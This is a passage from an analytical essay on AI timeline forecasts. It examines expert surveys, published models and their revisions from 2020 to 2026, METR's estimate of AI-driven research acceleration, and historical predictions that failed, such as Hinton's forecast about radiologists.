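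In the 2023 survey, predicted dates for particular tasks moved less than one would expect if ChatGPT had convinced researchers that AI was generally closer. Grace and colleagues compared the 32 tasks that were in both surveys and found that the dates moved only 1.0 year earlier on average, with 21 tasks moving earlier and 11 later. Most of these tasks were predicted to be less than ten years away, which left less room to move, but a proportional change would still have brought many of them forward by two or three years. ChatGPT seems to have affected researchers' general picture of AI more than their view of what particular systems would soon be able to do. This would make sense if the change came partly from the public mood of 2023, when open letters circulated and famous scientists reversed their positions, and partly from technical evidence.

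Many researchers probably moved their predicted dates earlier after ChatGPT, since the new survey date fits what Hinton, Bengio and others said at the time. How much they moved them is much less certain, because the thirteen-year figure also reflects a change in respondents.

### Every task or every job

AI Impacts asked a separate, randomly chosen group when all occupations would be fully automatable, meaning that machines could do each of them better and more cheaply than people. The HLMI question is nearly the same, but asks about tasks instead of occupations. Machines that can do every task better and more cheaply can do every job made up of those tasks, so full automation of labor should come no later than HLMI. Yet in 2023 the pooled date was 2116 for occupations and 2047 for tasks.

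Each respondent saw only one of the two questions, so no one contradicted himself. Respondents were assigned to the questions at random, so differences between the people cannot explain the 69-year gap. The gap was about as large in 2016 and larger in 2022.

Grace and colleagues say they do not know the cause, but they suggest some possibilities. Only the HLMI question included an instruction to assume that nothing disrupts science. The 774 people who got the occupations question had first estimated when truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers could be automated, and had then named a job they thought would be among the last to be automated. Thinking about specific jobs first may make it harder to imagine machines doing all of them. Respondents may also have thought of "occupations" as including more physical work, or have estimated when employers would actually replace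 people, although they were instructed to consider only feasibility.

Changing the answer format has a smaller but still very large effect. In 2023, respondents who gave years for fixed probabilities put a 50% chance of HLMI at 2040, while those who gave probabilities for fixed years put it at 2057. Nobody knows which format is more accurate, so AI Impacts weights them equally to get its well-known estimate of 2047.

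A reader could therefore choose 2040, 2047, 2057 or 2116 and truthfully attribute the date to AI researchers surveyed in the same month. These differences are larger than the change ChatGPT brought about. Someone with a settled view of when machines will do all human work should give about the same date however the question is worded. Most researchers probably have no such view and form an answer when they see the question, based on whatever its wording brings to mind. A single median date hides this and is misleadingly exact.

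The definition also causes confusion when people compare surveys. Zvi Mowshowitz points out in *AI Impacts Survey* that "every task" is a very high bar, because it covers physical as well as intellectual work. In spring 2026, LEAP's experts dated AGI to 2050, three years later than the researchers of 2023 dated HLMI. Yet LEAP's AGI is an easier target, because it excludes physical work and, according to Lee (2026) in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까*, may cost up to five times as much as a person. The later date doesn't show that experts had become more cautious, since the people, definitions and methods all differed.

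Changes between surveys are more trustworthy than the dates themselves, as long as the wording stays the same, because a bias that affects every survey equally largely cancels out when we subtract one from another. Between 2022 and 2023, both groups shortened the expected wait by about a third, although HLMI moved 13 years earlier and full automation of labor moved 48. The wait, counted from the year of each survey, fell from 38 years to 24 for HLMI (37%) and from 142 years to 93 for full automation (35%). The answer format doesn't explain the change, since even the format with the later result in 2023 gave an earlier date than the combined figure for 2022.

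### Scoring the milestones

The main forecast can't be scored because HLMI has not arrived, but some of the narrow tasks in the 2016 survey have now been done. Patrick Levermore checked these forecasts in early 2023 in *Scoring forecasts from the 2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*. By his judgement, ten of the tasks had been done by then, and the researchers had expected nine. Their median forecasts had a Brier score of 0.21. The score worsened to 0.26 when he lengthened their forecast waiting times by a factor of 1.5, and to 0.29 when he shortened them by the same factor, so the researchers had the general pace about right.

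The researchers were less good at predicting which tasks would come first. If ten of 32 tasks are achieved, a forecaster who gives every task a 31% chance gets about the same Brier score as the researchers did. That forecaster would need to know the total in advance, which is hard, but would need to know nothing about the individual tasks. Levermore's judgments were also partly subjective, and he counted only achievements that companies had made public.

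The 2022 survey's forecasts went out of date much faster. That summer, the researchers surveyed still thought AI was some years from writing a high-school history essay that would get high grades and pass a plagiarism check. ChatGPT could write a passable one that November, though teachers complained that it invented sources. It soon did well on other language tasks in the survey, such as answering open-ended factual questions.

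This miss is worse given that the survey counted a task as feasible once one of the best-resourced laboratories could build a system to do it in less than a year, if it chose to. OpenAI released ChatGPT within four months of the survey's close, so a system that could write the essay was already feasible when the researchers answered. OpenAI had finished training GPT-4 in August 2022, the month the survey closed. Much of the error was therefore about what laboratories could already do. Most researchers could not see what OpenAI had in its laboratory, so better forecasting skill would not have helped them much.

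Part of the error also comes from the method. AI Impacts asked about all the 2016 tasks again in later surveys, including any that AI systems had done in the meantime. A gamma curve puts all its probability after the date of the survey, so even a task that everyone considers finished gets a date in the future, and that date moves later every time AI Impacts repeats the question. This may explain why some of the 11 tasks moved later in 2023, and part of the three-year slip that Scott Alexander found between 2016 and 2022.

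The researchers' largest error was in mathematics. In 2023 they gave AI an even chance of solving a long-standing problem, such as a Millennium Prize Problem, by 2050. Todd reports that the median in the December 2024 survey was about 2054. The date moved slightly later in a year when OpenAI released its first reasoning model, though each question had so few answers that the difference may be noise. OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof came 21 months after that survey.

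The shape of the researchers' other forecasts helps us estimate how surprised they should have been, which we can't judge from a median date alone. In 2023 the pooled chance of HLMI reached 10% after four years and 50% after 24, which is close to what a constant yearly chance would give. If the forecast for mathematics had a similar shape, a median 30 years away implies a chance of about 2.3% a year, or about 4% by September 2026 and about 7% by the end of 2027. On this calculation, the 7% that Todd now regrets was typical of the field.

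The researchers also seem to have overestimated how hard their own kind of work is to automate. In 2023 they expected AI to install the electrical wiring in a new home in 17 years, research and write a high-quality machine-learning paper in 19, and prove theorems fit for the top mathematics journals in 22. AI proved such theorems first, and no robot wires houses. When AI Impacts asked for a job that would be among the last to be automated, the largest group of answers fell under "Computer and Mathematical". Christiano blamed the same tendency for his first reaction to the olympiad bet. But the order is weak evidence by itself, because the researchers' dates implied a 44% chance that the theorems would come before the wiring, if each had a constant yearly chance of being achieved and the two were independent.

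### Why early arrivals don't measure calibration

If the median forecast for a task is 2054, AI achieving it in 2026 would be early, but the task can't be late until after 2054. Anyone who checks long-range forecasts after a few years will therefore find plenty of early arrivals and no late ones, even if the forecasters were perfectly calibrated.

If forecasts correctly give each of a hundred unrelated milestones a constant yearly chance of happening and a median date 20 years away, about ten will happen within three years, on average more than 18 years before their median dates.

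A fair test of the forecasts counts every milestone and compares how many have happened with how many the forecasts implied would have happened by now. Levermore did this for the 2016 survey and found that ten had happened, against nine expected. The researchers' forecasts in 2024 implied a 4% chance that AI would have solved the famous mathematical problem by now, and it has. That is a bad miss, but a well-calibrated group would average one like it in every 25 such forecasts. The hundreds of other problems that AI solved in October 2026 are weaker evidence against the forecasts than their number suggests, because they are not independent of the famous one.

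Tasks with nearer dates will allow a better test of the forecasts. In 2023 the researchers gave at least a 50% chance that by 2028 AI would be able to build a payment-processing website from scratch, write a song indistinguishable from a new one by a popular musician, and download and fine-tune a language model without help. If AI still can't do these tasks, or the others with median dates before the end of the decade, when those dates pass, that will soon count against the forecasts as clearly as early arrivals do now.

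## Published timeline models and their revisions, 2020 to 2026

AI Impacts' surveys recorded the dates researchers predicted but not the assumptions behind them, so nobody can say for certain why the pooled date moved in 2023. A few forecasters publish the calculations behind their dates, so when they revise one, readers can see which assumption changed and judge whether the evidence justified the change.

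### Cotra's estimate from the brain

In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at Open Philanthropy, circulated *Forecasting TAI with Biological Anchors*, a long draft report on when transformative AI might arrive. She treated it largely as a question of when somebody could afford enough computing power to train such a system. Her calculation had five steps:

1. She took the brain's computing power to be about 10¹⁵ operations a second, a figure from a study by Joe Carlsmith, and assumed that a transformative model would need about ten times as much to run.
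2. She estimated how many operations it would take to train that model with the methods of 2020. A human brain performs about 10²⁴ operations in its first thirty years, which gave a low estimate. All the nervous systems in evolutionary history performed perhaps 10⁴¹, which gave a high one. She put most of her weight on estimates in between, which she got by scaling up the amount of data that existing neural networks need.
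3. She combined the estimates into one probability distribution.
4. She projected three trends. Better algorithms would halve the requirement every two to three years, and the price of computing would halve about every two and a half. The largest training budget would reach $1 billion in 2025 and then double every two years, up to 1% of national output.
5. The probability of transformative AI by a given year was the share of the distribution that somebody could afford by then.

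The estimates in between depend heavily on how long a model must act before it gets feedback. Feedback is immediate when a model predicts the next word, but it might take months when a model is learning to run a company, so each round of feedback requires far more computation.

Cotra's median date was about 2050, and she gave a 15% chance by 2036. Together, her three trends increase the amount of affordable training tenfold roughly every two and a half years, so a 1,000-fold error in step 2's estimate of the training required moves the date by nearly eight years. Using only her lowest estimate gives a date more than forty years earlier than using only her highest. Although the model specified prices and budgets precisely, its date came mostly from a judgement about which step 2 estimate to believe.

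In August 2022, Ajeya Cotra moved her median for transformative AI to about 2040 and raised her probability of it arriving by 2036 to 35%. Most of the reasons she gave in *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines* came from rethinking her model. She was now forecasting a somewhat lower bar, a system able to automate AI research, and thought it might learn mostly from short tasks, which favoured lower estimates of the computation needed to train it. She had also given too little weight to AI speeding up its own development, and had set the 2020 price of computing too high. She was also influenced by recent progress, as larger models had kept improving and some results had arrived faster than forecasters expected. But she could have made much of this revision in 2020, without any surprising results.

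### AI 2027 and the later dates of 2025

The AI Futures Project, a small group that Daniel Kokotajlo founded after leaving OpenAI, published its scenario *AI 2027* in April 2025. In the scenario, AI takes over programming early in 2027 and reaches superintelligence by the end of that year. The group has since revised its dates several times in public. These are the medians of Kokotajlo and his co-author Eli Lifland:

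| Date of forecast | Event | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Intelligence explosion | 2028 | – |
| August 2025 | AGI | End of 2029 | – |
| Early 2026 | Automated coder | Late 2029 | Early 2032 |
| April 2026 | Automated coder | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | Automated coder | November 2027 | January 2030 |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | 2027 | 2027 |

An automated coder is an AI that a leading company would keep even if it had to dismiss all its human software engineers. A superhuman AI researcher (SAR) is an AI that a company would prefer to a team of the best human researchers working without AI. An SAR is harder to achieve than an automated coder, so the November revision was larger than the dates in the table suggest.

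Many readers took the title of *AI 2027* to mean that the median forecast was 2027. Kokotajlo's median had been 2027 for years, but he moved it to 2028 while the group was writing. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* explains that the group kept 2027 because it was still his single most likely year, and because changing it would have been annoying. The most likely year is often earlier than the median. Suppose a forecaster gives 15% to 2026, 25% to 2027 and 15% to 2028, and spreads the rest over later years. Her most likely year is 2027, but the total doesn't pass 50% until 2028, so her median is 2028.

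Over the following months, several forecasters moved to later dates, even though AI was improving faster than before. Ryan Greenblatt, of the AI safety group Redwood Research, had thought 2025 might bring a leap, with AI systems reaching a time horizon of eight hours by August. Greenblatt (2025) reports in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* that the time horizon was doubling about every 135 days in 2025, compared with 185 in 2024 and 210 historically. Progress was about 50% faster than the long-run trend, but there had been no leap, despite much larger training runs.

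Forecasters who had given a substantial chance to a sudden leap in capabilities had to move that probability to later dates, which could outweigh the modest improvement in the trend. Kokotajlo moved his forecast to the end of 2029 the same month. A forecaster who had only extended the old trend would have had reason to move to an earlier date on the same evidence.

In December the team published the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), which predicts full coding automation about three to five years later than the old model did. The team attributes much of the difference to a lower estimate of how much AI speeds up AI research before it can do all the coding. This speedup compounds as each generation of systems helps to build the next, so a lower estimate at the start delays everything after it.

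### Grading the scenario

In *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) compared the scenario's first year with what happened. They found that AI had progressed at about 65% of the predicted pace on the quantities the scenario had forecast, and raised that estimate to about 75% in July as more data came in. In the scenario, AI fully automates coding 21 months after publication and then advances to superintelligence. At 65% of the predicted pace, full coding automation would take 32 months, arriving in late 2027, and superintelligence would follow in mid-2029. They also expected investment in computing to slow, which would add roughly another year.

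The results behind the average varied widely. The scenario predicted that the best score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of repairing real software, would rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but the actual figure was 74.5%. OpenAI's annualized revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly above the predicted $18 billion. For time horizons, the result depends on which curve is treated as the prediction. Progress was 1.04 times as fast as in a typical run of the April 2025 model, but 0.66 times as fast as the curve on the team's published graph, which contained an error.

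Lifland and Kokotajlo also judged that AI was contributing less to AI research than the scenario had predicted, mainly because they had lowered their estimate of how much it was contributing in early 2025. In December, their estimate of this same contribution had led them to push their dates later. They were estimating it from outside the companies, with little data.

### Two revisions after Claude Opus 4.6

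On 14 January 2026, Cotra, who by then worked at METR, forecast the longest time horizon at a 50% success rate that METR would measure by the end of the year. The best system at the time, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, had a time horizon of about five hours. The trend since 2019 implied a little under 20 hours by December. She raised this to 24 hours because recent progress might be faster than that trend, and gave 15 and 40 hours as her 20th and 80th percentiles.

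Anthropic released Opus 4.6 the next month, and METR put its time horizon at about 12 hours. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, published on 5 March, Cotra (2026) called her forecast much too conservative and guessed that time horizons would exceed 100 hours by the end of the year.

The measurement alone did not justify such a large change. Extending the old trend from 12 hours in February gives about 35 hours by the end of December, which is inside her original range. To pass 100 hours by then, the time horizon would have to double about every three and a quarter months. METR's 95% interval for Opus 4.6 was also wide, from 5.3 to 66 hours, because its tests contained few tasks that long. At the bottom of that interval, Opus 4.6 would be hardly better than its predecessor.

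Cotra knew this and also relied on other evidence. Opus 4.6 had solved 14 of METR's 19 longest software tasks at least once, and AI agents had built a web browser and a C compiler, jobs that would take people weeks or months. Her revision was probably in the right direction, but it depended on her judgement of how impressive the systems were and could not be derived from the trend. She made a clearer mistake in January, when she moved only from just under 20 hours to 24. At the pace Greenblatt had reported for 2025, five hours would grow to more than 30 in a year.

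Cotra also doubted that anyone could measure the answer. METR had almost run out of hard enough tasks, and very long tasks may not be difficult in a different way from shorter ones. Teams routinely split a year-long project into pieces of a few weeks, though nobody can usefully divide an hour of debugging among ten people. An AI that handles 80-hour tasks might therefore manage projects of almost any size by dividing them up, and a forecast in hours would then no longer mean much. Cotra thought this would probably not work completely, since people on a project benefit from understanding all of it.

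Kokotajlo and Lifland responded to the same model four weeks later. Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026), in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, give four main reasons for moving their dates earlier:

- METR had released a new version of its time-horizon measurements, which showed a faster trend.
- They added newly tested models, including Opus 4.6.
- They shortened their estimate of the current doubling time from 5.5 months to 4 (Kokotajlo) and 4.5 (Lifland).
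- Kokotajlo lowered the time horizon that an automated coder would need, at 80% success, from three years to one.

A simplified calculation shows how much each of Kokotajlo's changes mattered. In spring 2026 the time horizon at 80% success was about 1.5 hours. Three years of full-time work is about 6,000 hours, which is 12 doublings away. At 5.5 months each, that takes 66 months, and at 4 months each it takes 48. Lowering the requirement to one year saves another one and a half doublings, or about 6 months. The faster trend therefore did about three times as much as the lower requirement. (The team's full model lets progress accelerate, so its dates are earlier than these and moved less.)

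The first two reasons are mostly the evidence for the third, so they do not add to it. The fourth is a judgement. Kokotajlo lowered the time horizon he thought an automated coder would need because Opus 4.6 impressed him, although no one has measured what the requirement is. Publishing a model lets others criticise such a judgement, but the forecaster still has to make it.

### Three methods that agreed

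In August the team changed its dates only slightly. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, added two ways of estimating when an automated coder would arrive, because they had come to distrust the link with time horizons. One extends AI companies' revenue. The other, their favourite, extends coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers. An uplift of 1 means no help at all, so they assume that the uplift minus 1 grows exponentially:

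time to automated coder = doubling time × log₂[(uplift needed − 1) / (uplift now − 1)]

Kokotajlo estimated an uplift of 2 at present, an uplift of 20 for an automated coder, and a doubling time of 5 months. These estimates give 5 × log₂(19), or about 21 months, and so a date of May 2028.

Kokotajlo had poor evidence for his starting uplift value of 2, which was a compromise between two estimates. Anthropic's staff had estimated their uplift at 4 in April, while a METR study of software developers had found between 1.04 and 1.2. METR considered that range too low because developers who expected AI to help them were less willing to take part. Kokotajlo's doubling time was longer than the staff surveys implied, partly because he deferred to Lifland and Greenblatt.

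All three methods gave similar dates, which the team found somewhat encouraging. But the same people had chosen the inputs for each method, and a shared misjudgement about the pace of progress would affect all of them. The three authors' own forecasts for an automated coder differed much more:

| Forecaster | 10% chance by | 50% chance by | 90% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | January 2027 | November 2027 | April 2030 |
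| Halstead | January 2027 | January 2029 | January 2050 |
| Lifland | June 2027 | January 2030 | October 2070 |

The forecasters had built one model together and seen the same data, but their 90% dates were forty years apart. All three forecasts assumed that companies would go as fast as technically possible.

### METR's estimate of the acceleration

Between mid-August and late October 2026, a small METR team examined whether AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. The team studied internal data on released and unreleased models, computing, and staff surveys, and interviewed about 15 employees. In early November, it concluded that Anthropic was improving its models at about twice its historical pace, though it would not have been surprised by any figure from 1.3 to 3 times that pace. It tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI itself.

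The public part of the argument relies on Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark results into one scale. Chan and Huamani (2026), in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, quote METR's finding that Anthropic had made as much progress on benchmarks in the past year as in the two years before. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, and found no bottleneck likely to stop the acceleration within a year.

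The factor of two depends on how it is calculated. Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that different ways of analysing the benchmarks give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and that including other companies' models lowers the estimate to 1.4. The benchmarks also consist mostly of tasks with clear answers. If progress on less well-defined work has not sped up, the factor of two overstates how fast AI is becoming useful to researchers.

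METR says in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that it had stronger evidence than it could publish. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that the team had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help competitors, according to METR, which adds that much of this material had several plausible interpretations. Outsiders who revised their dates because of the report were therefore mainly trusting METR's expert judgement, which is reasonable with a careful and independent group, rather than checking a model.

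### The jump in November

Five days later the AI Futures Project published its largest revision, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), which converted METR's figures into a 1.7-fold acceleration due to AI alone (2^0.8 ≈ 1.74). In August, the probability of an acceleration that large by November had been under 4% even in Kokotajlo's version of the model, the most aggressive of the three. Its authors now all thought that SAR would probably arrive in 2027 unless companies deliberately slowed down, and gave a 35 to 65% chance that AI better than top experts at virtually every task would exist before 2028. In August, Kokotajlo had given SAR only a 50% chance of arriving before 2029.

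Lifland changed his forecast the most. His August percentiles imply less than a 20% chance of an automated coder by the end of 2027, and SAR is a harder milestone to reach.

The team tried several ways of dating SAR:

| Method | Date for SAR |
|---|---|
| Extend recent growth in AI's "research taste", its skill at choosing experiments | July or September 2027 |
| Extend the speed-up that staff report | Mid-2028 |
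| Extend the share of Anthropic's research tasks that AI has automated | Late 2027 |
| Extend the research speed-up gained from each point on the capabilities index | July or December 2027 |
| Use a simple model by the researcher Tom Davidson | Some time in 2027 |
| Keep only the full model's runs that match the 1.7-fold acceleration | February 2027 |

For the last method, the team simulated many futures with different inputs, kept those that showed a 1.7-fold acceleration in November 2026, and looked at when SAR arrived in them. When they also required a 1.2-fold acceleration in May, the date moved later because the remaining runs had slower growth. Most of the methods depend on METR's estimate or on figures about Anthropic, so if the true acceleration is much smaller, several of these dates will move later.

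Filtering the runs this way also treats METR's estimate as a fact. Suppose the model's 4% was sound, METR would report an acceleration this large in 80% of the cases where it was real, and it would do so by mistake in 10% of the others. The chance that the acceleration is real would then be

(0.04 × 0.8) / (0.04 × 0.8 + 0.96 × 0.1) = 25%

The team either gave METR more credit than this or had stopped trusting its own 4%. There were good reasons for both, since Anthropic's automation figures pointed the same way and the model had relied on guesses about this quantity. The revision differed from April's, which came from changes to a few named inputs. In November the team looked for the faulty input or assumption in its model, reached no firm conclusion, and moved its dates anyway.

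In February the team had judged that AI's contribution to research was behind the original *AI 2027* scenario, but in November it used the new evidence to calculate that the contribution was five months ahead. By then, the doubt about early speed-ups that had pushed back the forecast dates in December 2025 looked like a mistake.

### Christiano and Patel

Paul Christiano, who has led the Alignment Research Center and recently joined OpenAI's board, told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in a 2026 interview (*Paul Christiano*) that he saw perhaps a one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year if developers do not slow down. He put the risk of an AI takeover in that year closer to 10% than to 1%.

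When he made his olympiad bet in 2021–22, Christiano gave transformative AI a 25% chance by 2040, or about 1.5% a year if spread evenly. His new figure for a single year is more than twenty times as high, and it is for superintelligence, which is harder to reach than transformative AI. The forecast will be hard to score if companies slow down, as he urges them to.

Patel had changed his own mind a few days before the interview appeared. Earlier in 2026 he would have said that superintelligence was at least "the better part of a decade" away. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (Patel, 2026), he expects it by 2030 and possibly in 2027. He cites METR's report and the companies' figures, such as Anthropic's estimate that Claude led 26% of its AI research and development in August, up from under 1% in February. But his main argument starts from mathematics.

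AI systems have solved famous problems but have shown little ability to ask deep questions or found new fields. Patel accepts that this is a serious limitation in mathematics, where people want understanding more than a list of settled conjectures. He thinks it matters much less in AI research, where a company mainly wants to know whether a change makes training cheaper or the model better. A system that tries thousands of combinations of known ideas and keeps what works would be very valuable there. He adds that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, might have appeared two years earlier if researchers had combined ideas that already existed.

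The analogy works well for the part of AI research that a computer can score quickly. It is weaker for experiments that need large amounts of computing, because a checker can test a proof in minutes, while the value of a training method may show only in a large, expensive run. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026), Patel still holds that current models lack basic learning abilities and that this limits their usefulness in ordinary jobs. But he has changed his mind about whether AI must acquire those abilities before it can speed up AI research.

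### Objections to the November revisions

The economist Karthik Tadepalli had largely endorsed METR's findings in an earlier explainer, but by 22 November he was much less comfortable with them. METR had ruled out training compute as the cause of the acceleration, but Tadepalli (2026) points out in *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027* that it had not ruled out the compute researchers use for experiments. A model by Greenblatt implies that if experiment compute grew at twice its usual rate, overall progress would speed up by a factor of 1.24 with no extra help from AI. Anthropic had a strong incentive to buy more experiment compute, because researchers who work faster can make use of more experiments.

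This objection matters even if the company bought the extra computing power because of AI. A speed-up that comes from AI doing more of the work can lead to further speed-ups at little cost, but if it also requires more chips every month, it can grow only as fast as the company can obtain them.

Tadepalli also doubts that AI helps researchers as much as the revised forecasts need it to. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, had worked out how much help a doubling of overall progress would imply:

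1. Progress comes from better algorithms and from more training compute. If compute grows at its old rate, algorithms must improve two to three times as fast as before.
2. Better algorithms come from researchers' work and from experiments. If the two matter about equally, the work must speed up by the square of that figure, or 4 to 9 times.
3. Researchers use up the easier ideas sooner when they work faster, so sustaining the pace takes more, perhaps a factor of 10.

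Her result is close to the factor of 12 that Anthropic's staff reported in informal polls in October. Tadepalli thinks such figures are wildly implausible. He calculates that if AI made every researcher even seven times as fast, Anthropic should prefer losing 98% of its researchers to losing its AI. (This follows if research output grows with the square root of the number of researchers, because a sevenfold speed-up would then make up for having only one forty-ninth, or about 2%, of the researchers.) When OpenAI asked its researchers a similar question, the median answer was that they would give up 40% of their colleagues to have current models instead of GPT-5.2. By the same reasoning, this implies a speed-up factor of only about 1.3.

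Asking people what they would give up is a better method than asking them for a multiple, because it makes them consider their whole job and not just the tasks where AI saved them the most time. But GPT-5.2 was already useful, so the OpenAI figure measures only what later models added, and it comes from a different company. Both surveys could be partly right, but the gap between 1.3 and 12 is so large that a forecast based on either number is unreliable.

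Tadepalli's other main objection concerns the step from SAR to AI that beats experts at everything. The AI Futures model treats this step as further AI research, which SAR would do quickly. People who expect a long wait have usually argued that the difficulty lies elsewhere, for instance in collecting data about work outside AI companies. METR studied only research at Anthropic, so its report gives them no reason to change their minds about this. Ege Erdil of Mechanize, whose view is closer to theirs, sees about a 20% chance that AI will surpass every human expert through an intelligence explosion before 2029. According to Patel (2026), in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, Kokotajlo puts the chance above 50%, and Erdil's median for full automation is 2040.

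Davidson makes a similar distinction, although he accepts more of METR's conclusion. In *Updates from METR report* (2026), he moves strongly towards an earlier date for automating AI research, but only moderately towards an intelligence explosion afterwards. A twofold speed-up from AI labour refutes the claim that a shortage of computing power would prevent any acceleration from the start. But a shortage could still limit progress at five or ten times the old pace, which he always considered the more plausible version of the argument.

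Zvi Mowshowitz objects more to the timing of the revisions than to their direction. In *Quickly, There's No Time* (2026), he writes that many of them look like people "fixing their failure to update previously". The AI companies had been saying for months that AI was speeding up their research. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), he notes that six weeks before METR's report, Anthropic had published an estimated speedup of at least 1.5, while Greenblatt had expected only 1.15 to 1.3 for the year. Mowshowitz says he made his own major revisions earlier, and he puts the probability of SAR in 2027 at somewhat under 50%.

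Forecasters had reason to discount Anthropic's own figures, since the company was preparing to go public and would benefit from seeming to be ahead. But a forecaster who gave Anthropic's estimate even odds of being right should still have made about half of the November revision in September.

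## Predictions that came true late or not at all

Almost every large revision since 2020 has moved a predicted date earlier, but some of the field's best-known forecasts were for advances that came late or not at all.

### Early predictions of human-level AI

Herbert Simon predicted in 1965 that machines would be able to do any human work by 1985, but they could not. Marvin Minsky, a co-founder of MIT's AI laboratory, wrote in 1967 that the problem of creating artificial intelligence would be largely solved within a generation. In 1970 *Life* magazine quoted him as predicting "a machine with the general intelligence of an average human being" in three to eight years, though Minsky later said the magazine had misquoted him.

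Most of their colleagues were more cautious. In the early 1970s Donald Michie, a British AI pioneer, surveyed 63 researchers, and their median estimate was that human-level AI was fifty years away, according to AI Impacts' *Similarity Between Historical and Contemporary AI Predictions*. The figure is rough because he apparently offered no option between twenty and fifty years, but it is much later than Simon's prediction.

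*How We're Predicting AI* (Armstrong and Sotala, 2012) drew on 257 predictions about AI, which two researchers at the Singularity Institute, now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), had collected from literature going back to 1950. Of these, 95 gave a date for human-level AI. Armstrong reduced each one to a single year, using the midpoint if the forecaster gave a range and the year human-level AI became 50% likely if the forecaster gave one.

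About a third of the expert predictions (21 of 62) put human-level AI 16 to 25 years ahead, as did 13 of the 33 non-expert predictions. The 15 predictions that had already failed had much the same spread. Armstrong and Sotala concluded that experts showed no sign of predicting better than amateurs, and that recent predictions probably suffered from the same errors as the failed ones. They also tested the old joke that experts predict AI will arrive just in time to save them from dying. They found little support for it, since only 12 of 55 predictions fell within five years of the forecaster's expected death.

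The comparison of experts with amateurs turned out to be a mistake. As Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, explains, the two had apparently misread a column of their spreadsheet. It recorded whether a prediction relied on expert authority, not whether an expert had made it, so Rodney Brooks, Ray Kurzweil and several others appeared on both sides of the comparison. Armstrong then regrouped the predictions by the forecaster's field:

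| Group | Share predicting AI in 10 to 25 years | Share predicting it in more than 75 years |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers working on general AI | 54% | 8% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Others | 13% | 50% |
| Everyone | 36% | 22% |

The groups differ, although Armstrong called the data "incredibly sparse". Researchers who had chosen to work on general AI were twice as likely as other AI researchers to expect it in 10 to 25 years. Every group except "others" favored that range.

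AI Impacts points out a separate flaw in the comparison with failed predictions. A ten-year prediction can fail much sooner than a thirty-year one. Suppose that in each of 1980, 1990 and 2000, one person predicted AI in 10 years, another in 20 and a third in 30. By 2005 the failures would be two ten-year predictions and one twenty-year prediction, although people had chosen all three lengths equally often. Failed predictions should therefore tend to be shorter than the full set, so the close match that Armstrong and Sotala found doesn't show that newer predictions repeat the old errors.

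AI Impacts cleaned the *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset* by removing duplicates and survey results, among other things, which left 65 predictions. In statements made since 2000, the median predicted date is 2033 for researchers on general AI and 2051 for other AI researchers. Surveys of similar people give dates roughly a decade later than public statements do, probably because people with exciting views are keener to publish them. A history built from quotations will therefore make researchers look more optimistic than they were. Most of the predicted dates have not yet passed, so these predictions can't show that experts usually expect AI too early.

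### Hinton's advice on radiologists

At a machine-learning conference in Toronto in 2016, Geoffrey Hinton said that people should stop training radiologists. A young physician recalls in The New Republic that Hinton called it "completely obvious" that deep learning would do better than radiologists within five years, though "it might be 10 years". *A decade after the ‘Godfather of AI’ said radiologists were obsolete* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that he compared radiologists to the cartoon coyote that has run off a cliff and hasn't yet looked down. The economist Joshua Gans, who was there, remembers that nobody on stage, including Yoshua Bengio, objected.

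Gans separates two claims that Hinton combined. The first was a forecast that AI would read scans better than people, which was within Hinton's expertise. The second was advice about training radiologists, which assumed that hospitals would then need fewer of them. That assumption depended on many things outside his field.

The forecast of ability seemed accurate at first. In 2017 a model called CheXNet detected pneumonia on chest X-rays more accurately than a panel of radiologists. By 2025 American regulators had cleared over 700 radiology models, according to Works in Progress' *AI isn't replacing radiologists*. But most of them looked for one finding in one type of image, and a model's accuracy could drop by as much as 20 percentage points on scans from another hospital. General-purpose models could attempt any image but did much worse. On the 50 difficult cases in *Radiology's Last Exam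 (RadLE)* (2025), radiologists got 83% right, trainees 45% and the best AI model, GPT-5, 30%. Gemini 3.0 Pro later reached 57%.

In September 2026, at the end of Hinton's ten years, Alibaba's research arm and a hospital in Hangzhou published RADAR, a model that checks abdominal CT scans for 146 findings at once. *RADAR* describes how the model learned from more than 400,000 examinations and the reports doctors wrote about them. The model's average AUC was 0.913, which means that, given one scan with a condition and one without, it rates the first as riskier about 91% of the time. In a reading test, it was more accurate on average than 23 of 26 radiologists from 14 hospitals, according to 新智元's *Hinton错了！中国AI登顶Science，全球首个专家级通用影像AI来了* (2026).

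The forecast of "within five years" was wrong even as a prediction of AI's ability. "Ten years" was nearly right for abdominal CT, which radiologists consider one of the hardest kinds of scan to read, but nobody has shown the same for the full mix of images a radiologist sees in a week.

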